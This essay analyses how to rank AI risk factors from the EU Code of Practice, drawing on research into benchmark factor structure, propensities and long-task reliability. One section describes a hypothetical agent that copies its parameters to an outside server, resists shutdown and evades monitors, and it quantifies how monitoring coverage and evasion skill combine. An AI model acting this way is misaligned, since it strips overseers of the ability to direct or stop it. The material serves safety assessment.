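The oddest entry is inappropriate use, which the Code illustrates with using a model for something that does not match its capabilities or propensities. For instance, a hospital might rely on a model too weak to diagnose patients. The mismatch changes with the model's skill, so nobody can vary the skill while holding the mismatch fixed. Inappropriate use is an interaction between the application and the model, though the list presents it as a single factor.

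The release strategy affects several entries. If a company lets anyone download a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), theft of the model stops mattering, and the Code's security requirements no longer apply to that model. Outsiders can also remove the guardrails more easily, and the company can no longer oversee how people use the model.

A panel could fix part of this by dropping the broad entries and the entry on inappropriate use, and by treating the release strategy as part of the scenario. Editing the list would not help with deception or test recognition, because those entries already have distinct meanings and the overlap arises in the measurement.

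### Six entries in one loss-of-control scenario

The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In an example accident, an AI agent that maintains a company's computing cluster copies its own parameters to an outside server and keeps running there after staff try to shut it down. The measure used here is the probability that this happens within a year. For six of the Code's entries, the table shows what an expert would have to assume about the others before ranking each one high or low.

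| Entry | Ranks high if | Ranks low if |
|---|---|---|
| Access to tools and computing power | The agent has both the skill and the tendency to copy itself | It lacks either |
| Capability to replicate itself | The agent can reach its parameters and the internet, and tends to try | It has no such access, or never tries |
| Tendency to resist changes to its goals or seek power | The agent has the access and skill to act on it | It lacks either |
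| Capability to evade oversight | Monitors check most of its actions | Hardly anyone is watching |
| Level of human oversight | The agent often tries and seldom evades the monitors | It never tries, or nearly always evades them |
| Self-reasoning, including recognising tests | The company grants access on the strength of test results | The company restricts access whatever the tests show |

The two entries about oversight illustrate how strong this dependence can be. Let m be the share of the agent's actions that monitors check, and let e be the chance that a harmful action escapes notice when they check it. A harmful action then goes unnoticed with probability

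1 − m(1 − e)

If monitors check 90% of actions, raising e from 0.1 to 0.5 raises this probability from 0.19 to 0.55. If they check only 10%, the same improvement in skill raises it from 0.91 to 0.95. The improvement has nine times the effect in the closely watched deployment, although that deployment is safer at both levels of skill.

A panel could fix the deployment first, as reactor panels do. Suppose the agent has broad access, could copy itself if it tried, and works under monitors that check most of its actions. Access, skill and tendency then all rank high because, as in the earlier product example, removing any one of them would prevent the accident. Evasion also ranks high because monitoring is the main remaining barrier. A ranking that puts at least four of the six entries high gives little guidance, although several high ranks are to be expected when these six are among the most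 relevant of the 37.

A PIRT's other ranking, of how well experts understand each item, is more helpful here. The company chose the agent's access and monitoring, so it can look them up. It can test fairly directly, on an isolated network, whether the agent is able to copy itself. It knows least about the tendency, which may appear only in rare situations and may stay hidden when the model recognises a test. Research should therefore concentrate on the tendency and on how models recognise tests, since this makes the tendency hard to measure.

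### The case for three headings

That conclusion depends on keeping capabilities, propensities and affordances separate, which is useful in practice because evaluators assess them differently. They test a capability by looking for the model's best result and a propensity by counting how often a behaviour occurs. They can often read an affordance from the system's settings without testing the model.

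The remedies differ too. Samwald and colleagues suggest filtering out training data that might produce undesirable propensities, training the model to refuse some requests, and limiting access to vetted users. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses on affordances partly because companies can act on them now. Removing internet access limits what a system can do even if nobody has measured its capabilities or tendencies well.

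The Code brought together ideas that were already in use. *Recital 110* of the AI Act, which the Code cites as a legal basis, lists capabilities, autonomy, access to tools, release strategies and removable guardrails together in one sentence. The *Playbook* defines affordances as resources and opportunities for affecting the world, following 2024 work by Sharkey and colleagues. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which appeared a month before the Code, explains that capability tests can reveal a hazard, but judging how likely it is to cause harm also requires knowing the system's propensity to use the capability.

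Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, add a mathematical reason. More of a capability should never make success on a task less likely, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. A model that is choosing between bets can fail because it is reckless or because it avoids every risk. For a capability θ and a task of difficulty b, a standard formula from educational testing gives the probability of success as

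P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This curve rises from 0 to 1 as θ increases, and a sets how steeply. For a propensity θ, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P = A σ(a(θ − b₁)) σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here b₁ and b₂ mark the ends of the range in which the model is likely to succeed, and A scales the peak to 1. As b₂ goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears, leaving the capability formula. The hill shape is awkward for rankings made by changing one factor at a time, because a small change has almost no effect in the middle of the range but a large effect near either end.

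Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards different levels of four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of answering without enough knowledge. They wrote easy questions so that models would not fail for lack of skill. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks, and capabilities and propensities together predicted it better than either did alone. The two headings therefore cover different information, at least for these propensities.

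The benefit depended on the task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the earlier result to the habit of answering without knowledge, on benchmarks where half the questions could not be answered from the text. It concludes that some propensities help to predict behaviour in one setting and are irrelevant in another. A ranking of propensities would therefore have to change with the setting.

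Romero and colleagues also built tests for 28 propensities and designed each question to be sensitive to only one. A language model wrote the questions and labelled each with the range of propensity levels, on a seven-level scale, at which a model should answer correctly. A second language model estimated the ranges without seeing the labels. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of the 8,374 questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2%.

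This moderately supports the labels, but it is not evidence that the propensities are separate. The second model rated each question only for the propensity it was meant to test, so its ratings could not show whether a question about the need for power also measured competitiveness. The battery lists the need for power and power as a value separately because psychologists distinguish them in people. Romero and colleagues leave open whether the distinction holds for AI.

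### The case against

Evaluators can never observe a capability without some set of affordances. Appendix 3.2 of the Code governs how they draw out a model's behaviour. It requires up-to-date techniques that reduce the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it, such as adjusting its computing power, scaffold, tools and prompts, or training it further. At a minimum, evaluators must match both what people misusing the model could get out of it and the tools and scaffold of its expected use. These set-ups can be quite different, so one model may have two scores for the same capability.

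The rule also covers propensities, but it is harder to apply to them because a prompt or extra training that brings out a tendency may have created it.

Separate scores can also fail to show how much capabilities matter. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a model with several moderate abilities can act effectively in a suitable workflow, and that a narrow ability can have serious consequences when a model works through a powerful interface. It recommends examining both the individual capabilities and how they interact in the deployed system.

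Researchers disagree about the boundary between capabilities and affordances. The *Playbook* treats permission to run code as an affordance. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, classes running code as a capability and the agent's components, including the language model, as affordances. If two panels each followed a different one of these definitions, they would put much the same fact under different headings, as reactor panels did when they disagreed about what counted as a phenomenon.

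### Less attention to affordances

Ziosi and colleagues find that many AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities, such as weapons knowledge and automated AI research, and on some propensities, such as sandbagging. The frameworks cover affordances and deployment context less systematically. This finding rests on a literature review that cites the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, not on a count across the industry, but it fits the Code's rule that capabilities are all that risk tiers must mention. In the cluster example, a company with such a framework could measure the agent's skills carefully and still overlook the access and monitoring that determine how much those skills matter.

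The review also compares the limits that different industries set. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies more often set capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model becomes skilled enough. Unlike the aviation limit, which applies to the probability of a harmful outcome, a capability threshold applies to one input to risk and doesn't specify how much harm to expect.

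Ziosi and colleagues class the neglect of affordances as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning there is already enough agreement on what companies should do. They class interactions between risk sources as a challenge to risk management itself, because engineers developed many existing techniques for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour.

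## Whether benchmark scores reveal separate capabilities

Fourteen of the 37 entries on the European Union's list are capabilities, and a panel could sensibly rank them individually only if they were separable. Evaluators usually measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Since 2023, several research groups have used these correlations to estimate how many separate capabilities explain the scores, with results ranging from one to eight.

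### How factor analysis works

Psychologists developed factor analysis in the early twentieth century to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To apply it to AI, the analyst makes a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. A model's score on one benchmark predicts its score on the other almost exactly when the correlation is near 1, and poorly when it is near 0.

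The method tries to reproduce these correlations from a few unobserved quantities called factors. It writes each rescaled score z as

z = L₁f₁ + L₂f₂ + … + Lₖfₖ + e

Here f₁ to fₖ are the AI model's levels on k factors, and e is the part of the score specific to that benchmark, including noise. Each L is a loading, which measures how strongly the benchmark score depends on a factor.

In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Suppose tests of coding, mathematics and law have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Coding and mathematics should then correlate at 0.72, coding and law at 0.54, and mathematics and law at 0.48. If the measured correlations are quite different, the analyst needs another factor.

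Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, here 81%, 64% and 36%. Across the three tests, the factor explains about 60% of the total variance. It also explains 100% of the common variance, the part that comes from factors, because it is the only factor. Published percentages may refer to either total or common variance, so two similar figures may not measure the same thing.

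With several factors, many sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well. Analysts choose among them by "rotating" the factors until each benchmark loads mainly on one. They then name each factor, for example "reasoning", based on the benchmarks that load most on it. The name is an interpretation, since the calculation uses only the scores.

The analyst must also decide how many factors to keep. Most rules use the eigenvalues of the correlation table, which measure how much variance lies along each independent direction in the data. The eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, so an eigenvalue of 1 equals the variance of a single benchmark. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis, which is stricter in small samples, generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed those the random tables usually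 produce. Some analysts instead keep enough factors to explain a chosen share of the variance.

### One factor among the models of 2026

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied these rules to a public leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models under uniform conditions. The data, from 6 July 2026, covered 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning or effort setting, so the same model can appear more than once.

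Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work. In GDPval, for example, judges compare the quality of professional work, and in Terminal-Bench v2.1 a model carries out tasks through a computer terminal. The other eight cover academic knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results are based on those.

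Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a total of 12, and chance would rarely produce one above 1.79. The second largest was 0.91, below both Kaiser's limit of 1 and the chance level of 1.57, so both criteria supported keeping only one factor.

A single factor holds all the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the largest was. It held 74.5% of the common variance. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on this factor, which suggests that much of what it measures is how recent a model is. When Zhu subtracted the date trend from every benchmark and repeated the analysis, the largest factor's share fell to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was so wide that the true change could be zero. The share fell more, by 24 percentage points, when the analysis included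 only one configuration of each underlying model. Zhu does not treat the date trend as an error, since newer models really are better.

The four economic benchmarks did not form their own factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. When Zhu forced three factors on the date-adjusted scores, all four loaded mainly on the same factor. However, a test of broad knowledge loaded on it more strongly than two of the economic benchmarks did, and it correlated at 0.67 with one of the other two factors, so this is weak evidence of a separate capability for economic work.

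Zhu also hid the scores for each economic benchmark in turn and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. Some predictions used only a model's average score on the eleven, and others used its scores on three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the hidden benchmark or the configurations whose scores were being predicted.

With ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, the average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), with each benchmark scaled to a variance of 1. The factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. The scores therefore contain some structure that a single index misses, though it isn't specific to economic work.

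The improvement depended on the prediction method. Using three factors instead of the average raised the error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting, both of which combine many decision trees. This may be because tree-based methods do poorly with small samples. They had only 96 configurations to learn from, and they had already predicted less well than ridge regression from the average alone. Even so, a gain that disappears with other methods is weak support for a list of distinct capabilities.

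### How one factor and several can both be right

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a second dimension can be too small to pass a retention rule and still improve predictions. Parallel analysis compares the scores with random data that contain no general factor, so a very strong general factor leaves little room for any other factor to pass. Here the largest eigenvalue took 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven. The second factor needed 64% of that remainder to reach the chance level of 1.57. It had 37%, which is still a large share for one factor out of eleven.

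A prediction test is easier to pass because the extra factors only need to reduce the error slightly and fairly consistently, which they did with linear methods. Zhu concludes that anyone who says a benchmark measures something distinct should state which test it passed.

When Zhu hid one economic benchmark in the prediction test, the other three stayed among the predictors, so the factors could include information from very similar tests. Zhu did not hide all four together, which would have been a harder test of whether general scores contain enough information to predict performance on economic work.

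### From one factor to eight

The largest 2026 study that looks like independent support used much the same source. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) took scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. The closest equivalent in Zhu's data is the largest eigenvalue's 79% share of total variance, not the 74.5% figure.

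Earlier work had found more factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three across 29 models: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight across 60 models, including document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

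| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Some of the difference comes from the analysts' choices. Maimon and colleagues used more lenient rules and assumed that the factors were uncorrelated. As Zhu points out, that assumption spreads a strong general factor over several others, so it can't appear as a single factor. Some of the eight factors are also weak. The factor for social and ethical judgement, for example, has no loading above 0.38, so it explains at most about 14% of the variance in any single test.

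The eight factors nevertheless barely changed direction when Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models. When they extracted six or seven factors instead, some merged or disappeared. They describe eight as a practical compromise for their set of tests, not the one correct number. The set was also much broader than Zhu's, and a capability can only show up as a factor if several of the tests require it.

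A general factor describes only the tests used to derive it, and a standard set of tests can miss something. Haznitrama and colleagues give an example. They adapted Raven's matrices, a classic visual reasoning test in which the subject works out the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the image version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, though this figure is very uncertain because it comes from at most ten models.

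### What is left after removing size

If bigger models are better at everything, a general factor may only measure size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined this using 4,395 openly available models and 19 groups of difficult questions, covering tasks such as solving logic puzzles and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between scores on different groups was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but among models of the same size, those that do well on one group still tend to do well on many others.

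Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mainly a proxy for model size. Parallel analysis kept five factors in these data, and in a standard analysis the largest accounted for 72% of the common variance. When Kearns added model size to the formula and transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for their upper limit, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But the transformation alone gave 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale had broken up the dominant factor and adding size had made almost no difference to the shares.

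In Zhu's data, a similar transformation instead raised the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 92%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies covered different models and tests, but a panel should not treat such a share as a fixed property of AI. The ranking in the invented harm example also depended on the scale used.

A combination of one general capability and several specific ones fits some data better than either alone. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the leaderboard that Kearns used. They preferred the structure with a general factor and a further, unrelated factor for each of six benchmarks. It predicted hidden answers as well as any other structure. A structure with six unrelated factors and no general one predicted them almost as well, but fitted the correlations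 between questions less closely.

A benchmark's name is only a partial guide to the skill its questions require. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled questions between benchmarks, flexible structures could still fit well. Questions from different benchmarks also had things in common that none of the six structures captured. The sample is less varied than its size suggests, because many entries are modified copies of a few original models.

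In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) started by assuming a single capability. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the educational-testing formula described earlier for capabilities, with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks. This let them compare models that had been tested on different benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average. They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe what a model can do, but they chose it because it was simple and they wanted to see how well it would work.

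### Correlation across models and separability within one

All these results describe differences between models. A reactor-style ranking requires estimating what would happen if one capability of a given model were higher or lower and the rest of the scenario stayed the same. Correlations across models cannot show this. For example, height and weight correlate among adults, but a person can lose weight without getting shorter.

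A small calculation shows how separate capabilities could produce correlations as strong as Zhu's. Suppose that a model's coding score is t + u and its persuasion score is t + v. Here t is the developer's general investment in size, data and training, while u and v are separate efforts on coding and persuasion. If the three vary independently, with a variance of 4 for t and 1 for each of u and v, the correlation between the scores is

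4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

Zhu's average was 0.79. Yet in this example a developer could raise u and improve coding without affecting persuasion. Zhu says the real scores could likewise come from one capability or from several that improve together over time.

Separate factors also do not show that two skills are independent. The skills may have separate factors, and a low correlation across finished models, because developers have so far trained them in different combinations. Further training on one could still damage the other.

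Factors also depend on how much the models in the sample differ. If every model could write a working exploit, scores on a test of that skill would not vary, so the test could not contribute to any factor, even though a cyberattack might depend entirely on that skill. Reactor power ranked low in the Sandia study for much the same reason.

Finding separate factors would also not show that capabilities have additive effects on harm. Factor analysis assumes that each test score is a sum of contributions from the factors, but harm may depend on a product of capabilities, as in the invented example.

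### Evidence that one capability can change without the others

To test directly whether capabilities are separate, researchers would start with identical copies of one model. They would train one copy further on a single skill, or train it to remove particular knowledge (unlearning), and then measure every other capability again. None of the studies above did this. Their closest evidence comes from comparing models with different training and from changing the conditions under which one model works.

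Hardy and colleagues estimated how each factor varied with a model's size and type of training. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor and almost no change on the factor for following instructions. Models that the leaderboard labelled as tuned for instructions scored 1.82 higher on that factor and slightly lower on the general one. This pattern suggests that developers have at least two ways to change a model's scores, and that these affect the factors differently.

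The same tuning was associated with a drop of 1.03 on a factor for flexible, "soft" reasoning. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may weaken such reasoning. If so, the two skills are distinct but not separable. However, the estimate of the drop was much less stable than that of the gain, and tuned models may differ from untuned models in other ways.

Benchmark scores may also reflect developers' priorities. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the study's single scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Several of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. They call this weak evidence that the companies aim for different strengths. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which a second dimension combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.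 That dimension describes a company's typical mix of strengths rather than a single skill that a panel could rank.

Haznitrama and colleagues tested the same model under different conditions. In one task, a model had to search a set of boxes for hidden tokens and keep track of where it had looked. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when the state of the boxes was shown only in images and 0.99 when a text description was added. Since the task was otherwise the same, GPT-5 could evidently keep track of the boxes but had trouble doing so from pictures. This is good evidence that a model can be strong in one part of a task and weak in another. It is less useful for assessing the European list, whose entries are much broader, and it shows the effect of changing the input, not the model's skill.

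### Ability profiles from one model's answers

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) took an approach that does not use correlations between models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, they rated what each question demands and then looked at which questions a model could answer. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds, each running from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with a consensus of five people on a sample of the questions.

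Zhou and colleagues measure an ability using only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They group these questions by level of that demand, plot the model's success rate at each level, and fit a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, answered 62% of the relevant science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If someone added many copies of the hardest questions, its success rate would fall below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. New models from other companies would not change it either, whereas the factors in a factor analysis can change whenever the sample of models does.

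The resulting profiles separate capabilities that a general factor would merge. In the three model families that Zhou and colleagues tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding of other minds improved in models that work through a problem at length before answering. The comparison is again between models, but it suggests that knowledge and reasoning improve with different kinds of work by developers. The demand ratings also predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that learned directly from the text of the questions.

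The profiles do not fully isolate each ability. A question may demand as much logic as science, so a model could fail it for lack of either, and the method would count the failure against both. The ratings also overlap, with two correlations between demands above 0.8, both involving abstraction. Zhou and colleagues reply that such demands can still differ on particular questions and better-chosen questions would lower the correlations.

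Their explanation of how to read a profile also shows why the effects of abilities may not be additive. They imagine a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question that requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question requires 4. Raising that ability could let it succeed, but raising any of the others would not help. In factor analysis, by contrast, a high level on one factor can make up for a low level on another.

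### What a ranker may conclude

A panel can use a model's average score to summarise its general level and to decide which models need closer study. It should not count strong results on twelve correlated benchmarks as twelve separate warnings. It also should not delete a capability from its table just because its benchmark correlates with the rest, since a developer may still be able to strengthen or remove that capability separately.

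Within one model, a profile is a better starting point than a factor, as long as the panel compares it with what the scenario demands. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues used, with a slope of 2, an increase in ability from 3 to 4 raises the chance of success from 27% to 73% on a task with a difficulty of 3.5, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% on a task with a difficulty of 1. The same improvement could therefore rank near the top in one scenario and near the bottom in another. Capabilities close to the level that a harmful task requires deserve the most testing.

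A panel would first have to collect scores for many of the capabilities on the European list. Zhu's twelve benchmarks don't test offensive hacking, weapons knowledge or manipulation, so the strength of the general factor isn't evidence that these capabilities rise and fall with the rest.

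## How skills combine in long tasks

Even with an accurate score for every capability, a panel would need to know how the capabilities combine, because most serious harms would take an AI agent many steps. The simplest assumption is that the agent's chance of completing a task is the product of its chances of completing each step. If so, the panel could measure skills one at a time and calculate which matters most.

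### The independent-steps model

Suppose an agent must get all n steps of a task right, never repairs a mistake, and has the same probability p of success on each step, regardless of what happened before. It then completes the task with probability pⁿ. For a ten-step task, raising p from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing it from about 60% to about 90%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a level s is

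H = ln s / ln p

If every step of a task must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps when p is 95%, 69 when it is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would barely change a benchmark score, but it makes the tasks a model can complete half the time ten times longer.

Most tasks need several skills. Suppose an agent must find some information, write a program and debug it, with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. It completes the task with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. The table shows how much that figure rises when a developer adds 0.1 to the success rate of one skill.

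| Skill | Success rate | Gain from adding 0.1 | Gain from adding 0.1 once debugging is at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 0.9 | 0.024 | 0.072 |
| Writing the program | 0.8 | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Debugging | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.072 |

Debugging is the bottleneck at first. Once its success rate reaches 0.9, the overall chance of success is 0.648 and writing the program becomes the most important skill to improve. A given improvement in finding information now raises the overall chance three times as much as it did at first, although the agent's skill at finding information hasn't changed. If P is the overall chance and p is the success rate for one skill, adding an amount d to p raises P by d × P/p. The same addition therefore raises P most when it goes to the weakest skill, and its effect grows as the other skills improve.

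How often a task uses each skill also matters. Using a skill with a 98% success rate fifty times multiplies the overall chance of success by 0.36, the same as using a skill with a 36% success rate once.

Multiplying the success rates for each step gives the agent's exact chance of passing every step if each rate is its chance of passing that step given that it has passed all the earlier ones. Using scores from separate tests assumes that they can stand in for those rates.

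### Success rates and task length

METR, a research non-profit, has the best-known data on how success falls as tasks get longer. It runs AI agents on tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, plots their success against how long each task takes people, and fits a curve. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve falls to 50% success. In 2025, METR used 170 tasks and found that the time horizon of the leading agents was doubling every seven months.

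Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that the independent-steps model roughly explains these data. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work (a constant hazard rate), its chance of success halves with each fixed increase in task length, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, where failing any one can mean failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

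People did better on long tasks than this model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Given that rate, the model predicts 6% success on twelve-hour tasks, but people succeeded on more than 20% of them.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis.

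The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, and each fits better for seven models. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve. New data have not shown which curve is better, partly because recent models fail too few of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even an enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. METR (2026) also reports that correcting one modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

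Ord raised a more basic problem in a footnote in 2025. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard, with an agent half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The agent then succeeds on 45% of one-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant across the whole set, it would succeed on 20% of two-hour tasks, but the actual rate is 36%, because nearly all the successes come from the easy half. The hazard seems to fall with time even though it is constant within every task.

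Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with hazards that are constant, falling or rising within each task, depending on how the tasks differ.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these possibilities. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), cited by Zhao, found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, meaning that the agent always succeeded or always failed. If the runs were independent, about 60% would be unanimous. Much of the variation therefore comes from differences between tasks an agent can do and tasks it can't, rather than from chance differences between runs.

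When Zhao used this agreement to estimate k, no analysis gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. Some suggested a rising hazard, including those for all five leading models in METR's original data. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed, none of the ten leading models in the newer data showed a clearly rising hazard.

All these estimates, and the independent-steps model, depend on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this assumption.

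### The same step inside a longer task

Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before answering, chains of simple arithmetic. At each step the model multiplied its previous result by one listed number and added another. The 24-step task was the first half of the 48-step task, and the model attempted each of 100 chains eight times at each length. In the pilot experiment, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when it continued to step 48, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. The gap was 31.5 points for gpt-oss-20b, a model from another company, on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

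The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused much of the effect, even when Zhao asked for only the first half of the results. When Zhao set the second half as a new task, starting from the correct 24th value, its steps were about as easy as those of the first half.

An agent's own mistakes can also make later steps harder. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each word a number. Each turn, the model is given a word and must look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error when it answered without reasoning first. The models were much more accurate at both looking up numbers and adding them when Sinha and colleagues tested each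 skill separately.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones after a long history of correct answers, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy. A weakness in one skill could therefore lower an agent's success rate on every skill it used afterwards, and testing each skill separately would miss this interaction.

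Versions of Qwen3 trained specifically to reason did not show this effect, but prompting models to reason step by step did not remove it. Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, both with at least 80% accuracy. On the independent-steps model, these figures correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps and one in 1,900. However, reasoning does not remove every effect of length, because both of Zhao's models reasoned and still did worse on longer chains.

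*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss when the tasks were unrelated. The researchers chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several into one prompt. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy per question fell by about 7 percentage points when it had ten to answer, and smaller models lost more. Ordinary error accumulation can't explain this, because each question counted separately and a mistake on one did not make the others wrong.

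Li and colleagues attribute the loss to shorter reasoning. When a prompt contained k questions, the models typically wrote about k^−0.54 times as much on each as when it was asked alone, or 29% as much with ten questions. The loss was largest on questions that needed long reasoning and very small on very easy ones. But shorter reasoning can't explain all the effects of length. In Zhao's chains, Qwen3-8B wrote more per step as the task grew and still made more mistakes.

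Within one model, the questions with the largest losses were much the same at different prompt sizes, with a correlation of 0.81 after correction for noise. Between models, the correlation was only 0.24. A panel could therefore identify a model's fragile skills and expect them to stay fragile as its workload changes, but it couldn't assume that another model has the same weaknesses.

### Predictions that were too high or too low

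Researchers have long known that a model can have the separate skills a task needs without being able to combine them. Work on the "compositionality gap" in the early 2020s found that models could often state two facts correctly but not combine them to answer a question, and Skill-Mix (2023) tested whether models could show several language skills in one short text. More recent studies test agents, comparing their success on a whole task with the success predicted from their performance on its parts.

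Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a standard way to make that comparison. Evaluators first test the same agent on each stage of a task, starting from a prepared state in which the earlier stages are complete. They multiply the stage success rates to get a prediction, and then let the agent attempt the whole task. The result is

R = ln(predicted success / observed success)

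R is positive if an agent completes the whole task less often than its success rates on the parts predict. For example, an agent that makes each of four repairs with probability 0.8 should complete all four 41% of the time. If it manages only 10%, R is 1.41. Peng and colleagues stress that R measures the mismatch but does not identify its cause. Even a breakdown by stage shows only where the problem appears, and it may have started earlier.

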